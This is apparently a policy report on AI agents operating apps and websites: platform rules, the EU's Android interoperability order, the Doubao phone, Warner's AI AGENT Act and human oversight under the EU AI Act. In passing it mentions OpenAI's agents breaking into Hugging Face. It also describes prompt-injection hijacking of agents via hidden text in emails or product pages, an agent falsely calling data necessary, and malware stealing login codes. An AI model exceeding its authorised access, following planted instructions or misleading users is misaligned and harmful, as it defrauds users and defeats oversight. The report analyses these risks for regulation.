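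An agent can act inside another app in two ways. The app can publish a function, such as "change booking" in an airline's app, and the operating system passes the agent's request to it. Otherwise, the agent can read a screenshot and simulate taps. Functions are more reliable, and they make better approval prompts possible because the system can identify the request as a booking change. With simulated taps, the system has only the tap's position on the screen and can't easily distinguish the button that spends $340 from the one that opens the seat map.

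### What Apple, Google and Microsoft allow

The companies' developer and support documentation shows that they have drawn the limits in different places:

| | iPhone | Android | Windows 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside agents | Can't tap buttons in other apps | Can tap through the accessibility service, but Google's store rules restrict this | Can simulate clicks and keystrokes, as most desktop programs can |
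| The company's own assistant | Siri can call functions that apps publish | Gemini can also operate apps in a background window | Copilot was the first agent to use a separate "agent workspace" |
| Prompts | Siri asks for confirmation if the app's developer requires it | Gemini alerts the user before sensitive steps such as purchases | An agent in the workspace asks before opening personal folders |
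| Who can switch an agent off | The user, or Apple through its control of apps | The user, or Google through its malware protection | An administrator, or Microsoft by revoking the agent's signature |

Android's accessibility service, which exists for people with disabilities, lets an app read the screen and press buttons once the user has turned it on in the settings and accepted a warning. It would suit an agent well, but Google's Play Store rules forbid apps from using it to plan and carry out actions autonomously. Android also has a tool made for agents, Computer Control, but Google reserves it for its own services, such as Gemini, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

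Microsoft published its design for the agent workspace, an experimental feature, in late 2025. The agent gets its own account and desktop, so it can work alongside the user without taking over her mouse. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on. The user can then choose whether an agent may always open her folders, must ask each time, or may never open them.

Microsoft can offer this arrangement but has little power to impose it. An ordinary Windows program can read the screen and simulate clicks, so an agent's maker can ignore the workspace. Macs allow much the same once the user grants permission in the settings. On phones, the operating system's maker has far more control over agents.

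### The EU's order on Android

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires them to give other companies free access to the operating-system features that their own services use. On 27 January 2026 the European Commission began specifying what this means for AI services on Android. It published a draft in April and issued its decision on 16 July.

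The decision binds Google but can't lead directly to a fine. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that such proceedings clarify what a gatekeeper must do and don't assess whether it has complied.

The order covers 11 features. An outside assistant must be able to listen for its own wake word, see what is on the screen, act inside other apps and run in the background on the same terms as Google's services. Google must provide this for free on every manufacturer's Android phones. It can't add unnecessary prompts or require the assistant to be the phone's default. When Gemini gets a new function within one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time.

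Google has until 1 August 2027 to do most of this, and another year to let several assistants listen for different wake words at once. If Google complies, the traveller could say her agent's name, and the agent could find the meeting time in her email and use the airline's app in the background while she drives.

Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that the EU needs rules like these because antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. Google's previous Android case supports this. The Commission fined the company in 2018 over its licensing practices, and the EU's highest court rejected its last appeal in July 2026 (Law360, *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*). ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, objected that the draft would discourage innovation and amounted to regulating Android as a public utility.

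### Google as its rivals' examiner

The final order gives Google more say over who gets access than the draft did. Google may require outside assistants to meet privacy and security standards before they can use five of the features: screen automation, functions that apps publish, system settings, data that apps store on the phone, and suggestions based on what the user is doing. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and start taking applications on 1 May. It must answer each application within four weeks, so a company that applies on the first day should have an answer about two months before the August deadline.

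Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the order, observes that these are almost exactly the features most valuable to a rival assistant. The Commission says independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google, but Google approves those bodies, can revoke certificates and appoints whoever hears the appeals. Google can also suspend a certified assistant when there is "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could seriously and immediately harm users.

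Some of the conditions are vague. For instance, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder for a regulator to check than whether a function responds. In an earlier order on how other companies' devices connect to iPhones, the Commission had told Apple that a gatekeeper can't choose who benefits from Article 6(7). Wolters Kluwer thinks the likelier explanation for the change is that the Commission considers agents riskier than connected devices.

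The restricted list also oddly leaves out live input from the microphone, camera and screen. Google can therefore require a certificate before an assistant turns off Bluetooth, but not before it listens and watches continuously. For that, the assistant needs the user's consent on the same terms as Google's own services.

In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, Google argues that assistants already use Android's capabilities safely, that phone makers play a key part in vetting them, and that the order gives outside apps powerful permissions without that safeguard. The objection is partly reasonable, because customers will complain to a phone maker that installs a bad assistant. But if phone makers do the vetting, an agent company needs a deal with Samsung or another manufacturer before its agent can work fully, and the manufacturer may charge for the deal or prefer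 its own assistant. Google also doesn't mention that the order lets it do the vetting itself for five of the features.

Google has appealed to the EU's General Court, arguing that the order would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reports that Google announced the appeal on 29 September. Under EU law, an appeal doesn't suspend a decision unless the court orders a pause, so Google's February deadline stands for now.

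### Apple keeps Siri AI off European iPhones

The order doesn't apply to Apple, but the company sent the Commission 38 pages of objections to the draft. Apple wrote that if Google accepted the risks for Android, Apple was "not prepared to make those trade-offs for iOS".

Apple proposed what it calls a trusted OS agent, software inside the operating system that would take requests in ordinary language from outside assistants. It would limit what data the assistant receives, check the proposed action, ask the user to confirm where appropriate, and carry out the action. The traveller's assistant could get her flight changed without seeing the rest of her email.

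In June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, and announced that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it with that year's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) blames the law and says regulators accepted none of Apple's proposals, which included such an intermediary. Apple gave no date for a European launch, according to Stan's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026).

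The Commission has published a rather different account of what is holding Siri AI back, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026). Apple's Tim Cook and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the matter by video on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). In early November the feature was still missing, though the outlook was reportedly "optimistic". *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (mobiFlip, 2026) calls Apple's legal reason a pretext and suspects that Siri AI isn't finished.

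Whatever the reason, withholding Siri AI from European iPhones lets Apple avoid sharing its features with rivals, because a duty to give them the same access as Siri AI has little effect while Siri AI is unavailable there. Google would find it much harder to withhold Gemini, which is already on millions of European phones. European iPhone owners meanwhile get neither Apple's new agent nor an outside one with similar powers.

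### The Doubao phone

In China, a phone maker gave an outside agent nearly full control of a phone, and the companies behind some of the largest apps stopped it.

On 1 December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao phone assistant on the Nubia M153, a ZTE phone that cost 3,499 yuan (about $500). A user could ask the assistant to find the cheapest seller of a product, and it would search one shopping app after another and compare the prices.

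The assistant relied on an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software simulate taps in any app. Android reserves this permission for software that the phone's maker has approved and signed, so an app from a store can't get it even if the user consents. ByteDance therefore needed ZTE's cooperation. ByteDance said that users had to authorise the assistant to control the phone, and that they had to take over for payments and identity checks.

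Within two days, users reported that WeChat had logged them out after the assistant operated it. Tencent, which owns WeChat, told Chinese media that it had done nothing special and that the assistant had probably triggered its existing security checks. ByteDance disabled the assistant's use of WeChat on 3 December. Users reported similar trouble with Taobao, Alipay and several banking apps. On 5 December ByteDance announced further limits on the assistant in financial apps, in some games and in apps that pay users for activity.

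ZTE could make the phone deliver a tap to WeChat, but it couldn't stop Tencent's servers from logging the user out. A company whose app people can't do without can therefore block an agent even when the phone maker controls the operating system, and few people in China would keep a phone that couldn't run WeChat.

### Dual authorization

Tencent's position implies a principle that Chinese lawyers and standards writers call dual authorization, under which an agent may operate an app only if both the user and the app's operator agree.

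The idea resembles an older Chinese rule about data. In 2016 a Beijing court decided a case between Sina Weibo, a social network, and Maimai, a professional networking app that had taken Weibo users' data. The court held that before a company could collect such data through Weibo's interface, the user had to give consent to Weibo, Weibo had to give consent to the company, and the user had to give consent to the company as well.

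Industry associations, including Guangdong's provincial standards association, wrote dual authorization for agents into standards in 2025, before the Doubao phone went on sale. Chinese law treats these "group standards" as voluntary, but a judge may still look to them for accepted practice in a dispute. App operators also have some support from binding law. China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids companies to bypass technical protections to obtain a competitor's data.

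Dual authorization favors companies with many popular apps, which can build a capable agent without negotiating with other companies. In January 2026, Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, reportedly told employees that sending users' screens to the cloud was unsafe and irresponsible. The same month, Alibaba connected its assistant, Qwen, to Taobao, Alipay and its travel service so that users could order and pay in conversation. Qwen needed the same two permissions as Doubao, but Alibaba and its affiliate could grant the second themselves. A start-up has to negotiate with each app's owner, including owners that sell a competing agent.

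The EU's order applies the principle to only some of an agent's actions. An assistant can use an app's published functions, or data the app stores on the phone, only if both the app and the user have made them available. For screen automation, though, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. An agent could therefore still tap through an airline's app even if the airline publishes no functions. The order doesn't require the airline to allow this, and the airline could try to detect and block agents, as WeChat did. The US appeals court left Amazon in a similar position.

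### Is security a good reason for platform control?

Apple is right that user consent is a weak safeguard on its own. It cites a study by Yuhao Wu and colleagues in which 205 people set permissions for AI agents. Nobody chose appropriate permissions for every type of data, and 90% granted too many. When an agent falsely described data as necessary, 78.2% of users agreed to share it.

Something outside the agent also has to enforce the limits. Another study that Apple cites tested 13 leading models and found that hidden instructions in emails, documents or code could hijack all of them. On a phone, a hijacked agent with access to every app could read a login code in a text message and type it into a banking app. Criminals already do this with ordinary malware such as SharkBot, which used Android's accessibility service to intercept codes and fill in fraudulent transfers. The operating system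 can block such an action regardless of the model's output, and it can show the user a prompt that the agent can't alter. The user's consent also can't cover everyone at risk, since the phone holds other people's messages and addresses.

These are good reasons to have an approval gate in the operating system, but much weaker reasons to exempt the company's own assistant from it. Gemini and Siri AI read the same untrusted emails as any other agent, and the people in Wu's study would presumably be just as careless with a prompt from Apple. A platform knows more about its own software and can fix it faster, which justifies caution about an unknown developer but hardly justifies refusing a competitor that has passed the same tests.

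Apple's plans for the Mac also count against it. *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that Apple is launching Siri AI in the EU on macOS, a much less restricted system where outside assistants may already run. The Commission hasn't designated macOS under the DMA, so Apple has no duty there to give rivals the same access as Siri. Apple can fairly say that people expect more protection from a phone, but a Mac holds much of the same email, and Apple tolerates outside agents on it.

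The trusted OS agent would protect privacy better than letting every assistant read the screen. But Apple would see rivals' requests and control how well they worked. Suppose Siri and a rival assistant each get 99% of steps right, but the rival's requests go through an intermediary that misreads 2% of them. Over a six-step booking, Siri would succeed about 94% of the time and the rival about 83%, and users would probably blame the rival. If Siri had to use the same intermediary, the gap would disappear, and Apple would have a strong reason to fix the errors.

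### The evidence of self-preferencing

The European Commission found that on Android, voice activation, acting in other apps and understanding the user's context were "almost exclusively available to Gemini".

Google's motive is harder to establish. Companies often build a feature for their own product first and open it to others once it is stable, and Computer Control is new. The Commission didn't find that Google had broken the law by reserving the feature for itself. A week after the Android order, the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how businesses on Google Play direct customers to cheaper offers, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Neither fine concerned agents, but both are reasons to doubt that Google should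 certify its competitors.

Better evidence should be available once certification begins in 2027, including how many outside assistants Google rejects or suspends and whether those assistants show the user more prompts than Gemini does for the same purchase. Competitors may have trouble collecting it. The April draft would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones. Wolters Kluwer notes that the final order requires a public version of only the last report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for more.

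## The AI AGENT Act: a legal right to bring your own agent

The EU is using its Digital Markets Act to open Android to outside assistants, but no US law requires Amazon to admit an agent its customer has chosen. The AI AGENT Act, proposed by Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, would give users of the largest online platforms a right to delegate tasks to an agent and require those platforms to admit it.

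Warner published a draft of the bill for comment on 29 June 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The same day, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Warner cited the incident, although his bill mainly covers agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers.

The bill Senator Mark Warner introduced kept the main parts of his office's draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), judging by a summary from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Warner may have changed some of the draft's deadlines and wording before introducing the bill.

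### Which platforms and which agents

The draft applies to platforms that had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Amazon's store is an obvious candidate, but the traveller's airline may not qualify. An airline that flies 15 million people a month falls well short unless every member of its frequent-flyer programme counts as a customer, and the draft doesn't define "customer". AI services can also qualify, so a chatbot with more than 50 million US users would have to admit other companies' agents. The draft mentions phone operating systems only in its definition of social media, so it is unclear whether they would qualify.

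An eligible agent is a "custodial user agent", software that a user expressly authorises to act for her in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". It may manage her purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user", but it gets no access that she lacks.

### From registration to revocation

Suppose a start-up makes an agent that buys household goods, and a customer wants it to order batteries on Amazon for up to $30.

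The start-up must first register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC may let it register by attesting to its own compliance, but the FTC or a recognised certifier must then evaluate the registration within 180 days. The draft doesn't make clear whether the agent can use Amazon in the meantime. If it can't, a start-up that spends $100,000 a month could spend about $600,000 while waiting. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office defends registration as protection against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, citing the quiz app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

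The customer then designates the agent as her representative. The FTC has to write rules that let Amazon verify her request, while NIST has 180 days to identify open protocols for limited, revocable delegations. The $30 limit could therefore reach Amazon in a format NIST chooses. But the draft doesn't specify which purchases the customer must confirm, so her agent's maker decides, unless the FTC uses its power to set the scope of agents' access in particular kinds of business.

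Amazon must give the agent an interface on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms" and document how it works. If Amazon's own assistant can use the store, rival agents must get functionally equivalent access. Amazon also may not change its interface or terms with the purpose or "substantial effect" of unreasonably undermining agents' access. It would struggle to defend a blanket ban like the one it applied to Muse, and it would at least need a good reason to require an extra confirmation screen only for outside agents.

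Amazon may set thresholds for the number and type of requests an agent makes, and limit or charge agents that exceed them. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. The charge must be proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and the start-up can ask the FTC to review it. A flat fee on every purchase looks hard to justify under this rule.

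Amazon can still object on security grounds. The draft requires it to set privacy and security standards where they are reasonably necessary to address a threat, and to file them with the FTC, which publishes them. If the agent fails one of these standards, Amazon can block it immediately. Amazon must then give the start-up its reasons and send the FTC a report, which is made public with sensitive details removed. The start-up has 14 days to fix the problem, though the draft puts that figure in square brackets as provisional. Amazon may continue to block the agent until the start-up shows that the agent meets the standard.

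If the two still disagree, the start-up can appeal to the FTC. It has to show that the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information Amazon submitted, so a cautious refusal with a plausible reason would probably stand. Even if the start-up shows this, the FTC "may" restore access but isn't required to, and the draft sets no deadline for a decision. If the start-up lost 5% of its remaining customers each week it was excluded, it would keep 90% after two weeks but only 26% after six months.

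When the customer no longer wants the agent, she revokes the delegation. The FTC's rules must make this easy and ensure that Amazon is told promptly. Oddly, the draft then permits Amazon to refuse the agent but doesn't require it to. NIST's protocols are meant to put revocations into effect in real time, though, and the FTC could make platforms honour them.

### Who holds each power

| Power | Who holds it | Main limit |
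|---|---|---|
| Registering and removing agent providers | FTC | Removal requires a breach of an agent's duties |
| Certifying agents | Private bodies that the FTC recognises | No single agent provider or platform may own one or supply most of its revenue |
| Choosing protocols | NIST | They must be public and free of licence fees and patent restrictions |
| Setting security conditions | Platform | They must address a threat, and the provider can appeal |
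| Charging for heavy use | Platform | Charges must be proportional, and the FTC can review them |
| Delegating and revoking | User | Her agent's provider must be registered |

Private certifiers could become influential rule-writers. Each would check agents against its own published standards of conduct and technical practice, which must meet or exceed the law's duties. Certification creates a rebuttable presumption that an agent complies with its duties, so the FTC would have to prove otherwise. The presumption doesn't extend to a platform's security standards, so Amazon could still refuse a certified agent. The independence rule is also weak, because a certifier that got 40% of its revenue from Amazon and 40% from Google would satisfy it.

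NIST's choice of protocols could turn a de facto standard into one with legal backing. The draft doesn't require platforms to use the protocols NIST identifies, but the FTC could do so in its regulations. NIST may write model standards where no suitable protocol exists, but 180 days is little time for work that is usually slow. NIST would therefore probably choose from specifications that companies already use, which would favor the companies that wrote them.

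The draft needs some repair here. It defines an open protocol as one that governs how large platforms exchange data, which doesn't cover a start-up's agent placing an order on Amazon. It also gives platforms only 120 days to document their interfaces, so their deadline would fall 60 days before NIST's.

### What an agent owes its user

The draft's duties resemble those of a fiduciary, someone the law requires to put another person's interests first. Under the duty of loyalty, an agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. It may use her data only as far as its task requires, and may never sell it or use it for advertising or profiling.

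An agent's maker could still earn commissions. Suppose two shops sell the same batteries for $20 with the same delivery time, and one pays the agent's maker $1 per sale. Choosing that shop costs the customer nothing extra. If it charged $20.50, choosing it would breach the duty. Warner's office accepts such affiliate links as long as the agent doesn't put its own interests first. It also accepts advertising that doesn't depend on tracking people.

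These duties would also apply to a platform's own assistant. In Goodman's example, an Amazon customer who chose Alexa could expect it to serve her interests rather than Amazon's. Amazon could then hardly let Alexa recommend a worse battery because its seller had paid for a sponsored listing.

The duty of care requires the skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position. An agent must also keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. The shop has no right to see these records, and the user can have them deleted, so the shop might lack the evidence it needs in a dispute over an expensive purchase. An agent can't pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. Users can't sign away any of these protections in the terms of service.

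The draft places the duties on the agent, which is awkward because the appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity described such software as a tool. It also requires the company behind the agent to take "reasonable measures" to ensure compliance and holds that company responsible for a pattern of violations. When the FTC sets a fine, it must count each affected user as a separate violation. At a hypothetical rate of $1,000 per user, a fault that affected 20,000 people would lead to a fine of $20 million.

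### When the agent gets it wrong

Large fines would not necessarily help a customer get her money back. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. The bill doesn't settle whether the agent's booking binds her, or how she, the hotel, the platform and the agent's maker should share the loss.

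The draft leaves such problems to a working group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm from agents' fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake". The draft mentions harm to businesses and the government but not to consumers. The user can complain to the FTC, but the draft gives her no right to sue. Another bill in the same package, on sexual abuse images, would let survivors sue, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a separate House Democratic draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

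Prompt injection makes it harder to assign blame. If hidden text on a product page makes the agent buy 100 packs of batteries, the agent has acted against its user's directions, even if its maker took every reasonable precaution. The draft puts no specific duty on the seller who planted the text. Davis Wright Tremaine also expects disputes about milder cases, because sellers will write product pages to influence agents, as they now do with advertisements for people.

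A platform could exploit the same weakness by setting a security standard that demands a guarantee against injection, which would exclude every outside agent. But Amazon's own assistant would also fail that standard, and if Amazon exempted itself, rivals would have a good objection under the rule on functional equivalence.

### Checking an agent's loyalty

Goodman argues that the technical means to govern agents this way don't exist yet. A reliable record would have to show what an agent did and why, but models' explanations of their own reasoning aren't dependable enough for that. When several agents work together, it may be impossible to tell which one caused a bad result.

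The draft would require only records of actions, which software can already produce. Loyalty is much harder to check. A certifier could make test purchases and look for bias, but it would need many. If an agent wrongly favoured a shop that paid commission in 1% of its purchases, a test of 100 purchases would miss this 37% of the time, and a test of 300 would miss it 5% of the time. Even then, the certifier would have to tell bias from error. An agent that picks the more expensive batteries may have wrongly inferred that the customer cares about quality, and Goodman warns that such honest mistakes will be hard to distinguish from self-preferencing.

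Goodman doesn't consider this fatal to the bill, because a law can push the technology forward if the government builds the institutions to support it. That is plausible for test purchases and record formats, which mostly need money and agreement, but less certain for explanations of why a model acted as it did. Until those explanations improve, certification may show mainly that a company has good procedures, and the FTC would have to overcome a presumption of compliance based on those procedures.

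### The burden on small providers

*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, argues that the bill would let start-ups "compete on equal terms with the biggest tech companies". A right of access would spare a small agent maker from negotiating with Amazon, but the agent maker would have to deal with the FTC and perhaps a certifier, and meet the security standards of every large platform it used. If ten platforms each had their own standards, and each set took an engineer two weeks to meet, the work would take that engineer 20 weeks, a noticeable burden for a company with five engineers but hardly for OpenAI.

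Supporters can point to self-attestation, which could make registration cheap, and to certification, which Warner's office expects to speed up vetting. In his framework, Warner also promises regulation "swift enough to approve innovative user services". The draft requires neither self-attestation nor certifiers, so both depend on how the FTC uses its discretion.

The requirement also covers individuals, because the draft counts a person who runs an agent only for her own use as a provider. A hobbyist who sets up an open-source agent on her own computer would have to register with a federal agency before it could use Amazon's agent interface. The fear of another Cambridge Analytica hardly justifies this, because she has no other users whose data she could misuse. An exemption for personal use would be an easy improvement.

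Some agent makers may simply avoid the register. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill creates a separate "door" for agents and doesn't address those that control the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does. A company whose agent kept using the browser would have no guaranteed access, and Amazon could try to block it. But if the FTC decided that an agent posing as a human shopper wasn't "transparent" enough to be a custodial user agent, the company might also escape the duties of loyalty and record-keeping, leaving customers of the least scrupulous companies with the least protection.

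### A registrar the president can influence

An agent removed from the register could lose its guaranteed access to every large platform at once. The FTC's five seats and fixed terms were meant to insulate such decisions from the White House, but in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Goodman concludes that parts of the bill, particularly the registration requirement, may depend on more independence than the FTC now has.

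A president in a dispute with an AI company could press the commissioners to delay its registration or investigate its agent, and could dismiss those who refused. The FTC would still have to find a breach of duty to remove the company, but that may not be much protection for a popular product. An agent that gets 99.99% of purchases right will make 1,000 mistakes in 10 million, and an unfriendly commission could call many of them contrary to users' "reasonable expectations". The company could go to court, but the draft doesn't preserve its access while a judge considers the case.

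The FTC could also show favouritism by failing to act. If Amazon had the president's support, the FTC could leave an agent maker's appeal undecided for months without breaking any deadline. The public reports on refusals would at least let outsiders see such a pattern. Fixed deadlines for appeals, and continued access during a court challenge except in emergencies, would further reduce the risk.

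### Carterfone and number portability

Goodman sees precedents for the bill in US telephone regulation. In its 1968 *Carterfone* decision, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that telephone monopolies had to let customers connect other companies' devices to the network. In 1996, Congress required landline companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switched to a competitor, and the FCC later extended this to mobile carriers. Goodman credits these measures with making competition possible and encouraging innovation in related markets, eventually including the internet.

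After *Carterfone*, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, let customers connect outside equipment only if they rented a protective device from it. In the 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with a register of approved equipment. This history supports Warner's decision to pair a right of access with a public register instead of leaving safety entirely to the platforms.

But engineers could test whether a telephone would damage the network, and a telephone that passed would behave the same way in a customer's home. An agent that passes a test can still follow hidden instructions on a web page it reads later. An FTC register would therefore need continuing checks, which cost more than a single approval.

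Number portability is a weaker analogy for the draft. A phone number works with any carrier, but the information an agent stores about its user is harder to move. The draft lets a user obtain a record of the agent's actions but doesn't require the agent's maker to export her spending limits and preferences in a form that another agent can read. She could bring any registered agent to Amazon but still find it tedious to switch from one agent to another.

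Warner has tried a similar approach before. His ACCESS Act, which he first introduced in 2019 and Congress has never passed, would have required large social networks to let users move their data and delegate control of their accounts. When he reintroduced it in 2025, he argued that portability would let start-ups compete with the biggest social media companies (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). The *ACCESS Act of 2025* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025) names Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal as co-sponsors.

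### The House bill on agent security

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on 9 September 2026 (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). It is meant to help businesses and federal agencies find and stop dangerous agents inside their own networks.

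*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the bill would give NIST a year to publish standards for deploying agents securely. The standards would cover how to verify agents' actions continuously, test their security and reliability, and keep tamper-proof logs. Organisations would also maintain a machine-readable inventory of all their agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

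Warner's bill would stop Amazon from turning away a customer's agent without a good reason, while Gottheimer and Lawler's House bill would help Amazon keep track of the agents its employees and suppliers run on its network. The House bill would not give agents a right of access or create a federal register, so it would give a president much less leverage over individual companies than Warner's. It also would not help a start-up that a platform has shut out.

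Warner's draft, which lets users delete an agent's records, could conflict with the House bill, which calls for logs that nobody can alter. If Congress passed both, NIST would need to separate the user's personal history from the security log, or decide which rule applies when one file serves both purposes.

The House bill has support from companies including Palo Alto Networks, Infoblox and GoDaddy. The first two sell network security, so they could expect business from customers who need to find and monitor their agents. Other companies have less reason to oppose the bill because its standards are voluntary. But Sabin reported in September that AI bills had made little progress in this Congress, and that US officials were urging other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation.

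Warner's bill has a harder path because it would impose binding duties on some of the country's largest companies. Warner was its only sponsor at introduction, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

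## Human oversight as a legal duty: the EU AI Act and Singapore's bank rules

Warner's bill would give people a right to use an agent, but it mostly leaves open when a person has to confirm what the agent does. Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses this more directly by making human oversight a legal duty for some AI systems. It leaves the technical details to a committee that hasn't finished them. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has published a detailed design for checking each action of a bank's agent, but banks don't have to use it.

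### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies only to AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, divides the work between the provider, which has design and information duties, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

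Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve an action in advance. If a bank's agent decides loan applications, the bank could satisfy the article with a trained employee who monitors the decisions and can reverse them. The clear exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, although the law exempts some police and border work.

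High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and exam marking. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, and AI that affects the safety of those products can also be high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that tracks lobbying, reports an estimate that 10–15% of AI systems are high-risk. Shopping is on neither list, so Article 14 doesn't apply to the traveller's $340 ticket, even if her agent's maker has switched off every approval prompt.

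The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier moved them to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products to 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts systems already on the market when the duties start until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Agent makers replace their models every few months, so whether an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

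### When an ordinary agent becomes high-risk

The Act classifies Annex III systems mainly by intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works well for a program that only scores loan applicants, but less well for a general-purpose agent.

Suppose a small hotel uses one agent for all its office work. Ordering towels isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. Scheduling job interviews probably isn't either, because the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks. But ranking job applicants is high-risk under Annex III.

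If the agent's maker never intended it for hiring, the hotel has changed its purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25. The hotel then has to meet Article 14's design duties for software it didn't write. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to help by supplying documentation, known limitations and technical access. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the agent's terms can be enough to leave the hotel without a right to the information it needs to meet its design duties.

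The position is less clear if nobody asks for a ranking. An agent told to "sort out the summer hiring" might rank the applicants as one step of the job, even though the manager never knowingly changed the agent's purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification also cover complex or interconnected systems, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. A cautious maker could program the agent to stop and ask before it starts a high-risk task. Article 14 doesn't clearly require this, because it applies only to systems already classed as high-risk.

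Two agents that do the same work can also have different supervisors. Under the amendments, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. If Google sold an agent for ranking applicants, the AI Office would supervise it. If a start-up sold one that ran on Google's model, a national authority normally would. The two supervisors might disagree about how much human oversight is enough.

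### How the law becomes a technical rule

Article 14 doesn't define "effective" oversight, so companies need something more specific to build to. The EU usually provides this through harmonised standards. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission first sends a request to one or more of Europe's three recognised standards organisations. For high-risk AI, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC in 2023 and revised it in 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and national standards bodies then collect comments and vote. According to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the national bodies had 12 weeks to do this for an earlier JTC 21 draft, and 17 partner organisations, such as the European Trade Union Confederation, could also comment. Once CEN and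 CENELEC have finished a standard, the Commission assesses it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The standard gains legal effect when it is cited. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* explains that systems that conform to a cited standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show in another way that its oversight is effective. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so no outside body checks their oversight measures before the product goes on sale.

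JTC 21 has completed this process once, for EN 18286, a standard on quality management. The public enquiry began on 30 October 2025, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

### The draft standard on human oversight

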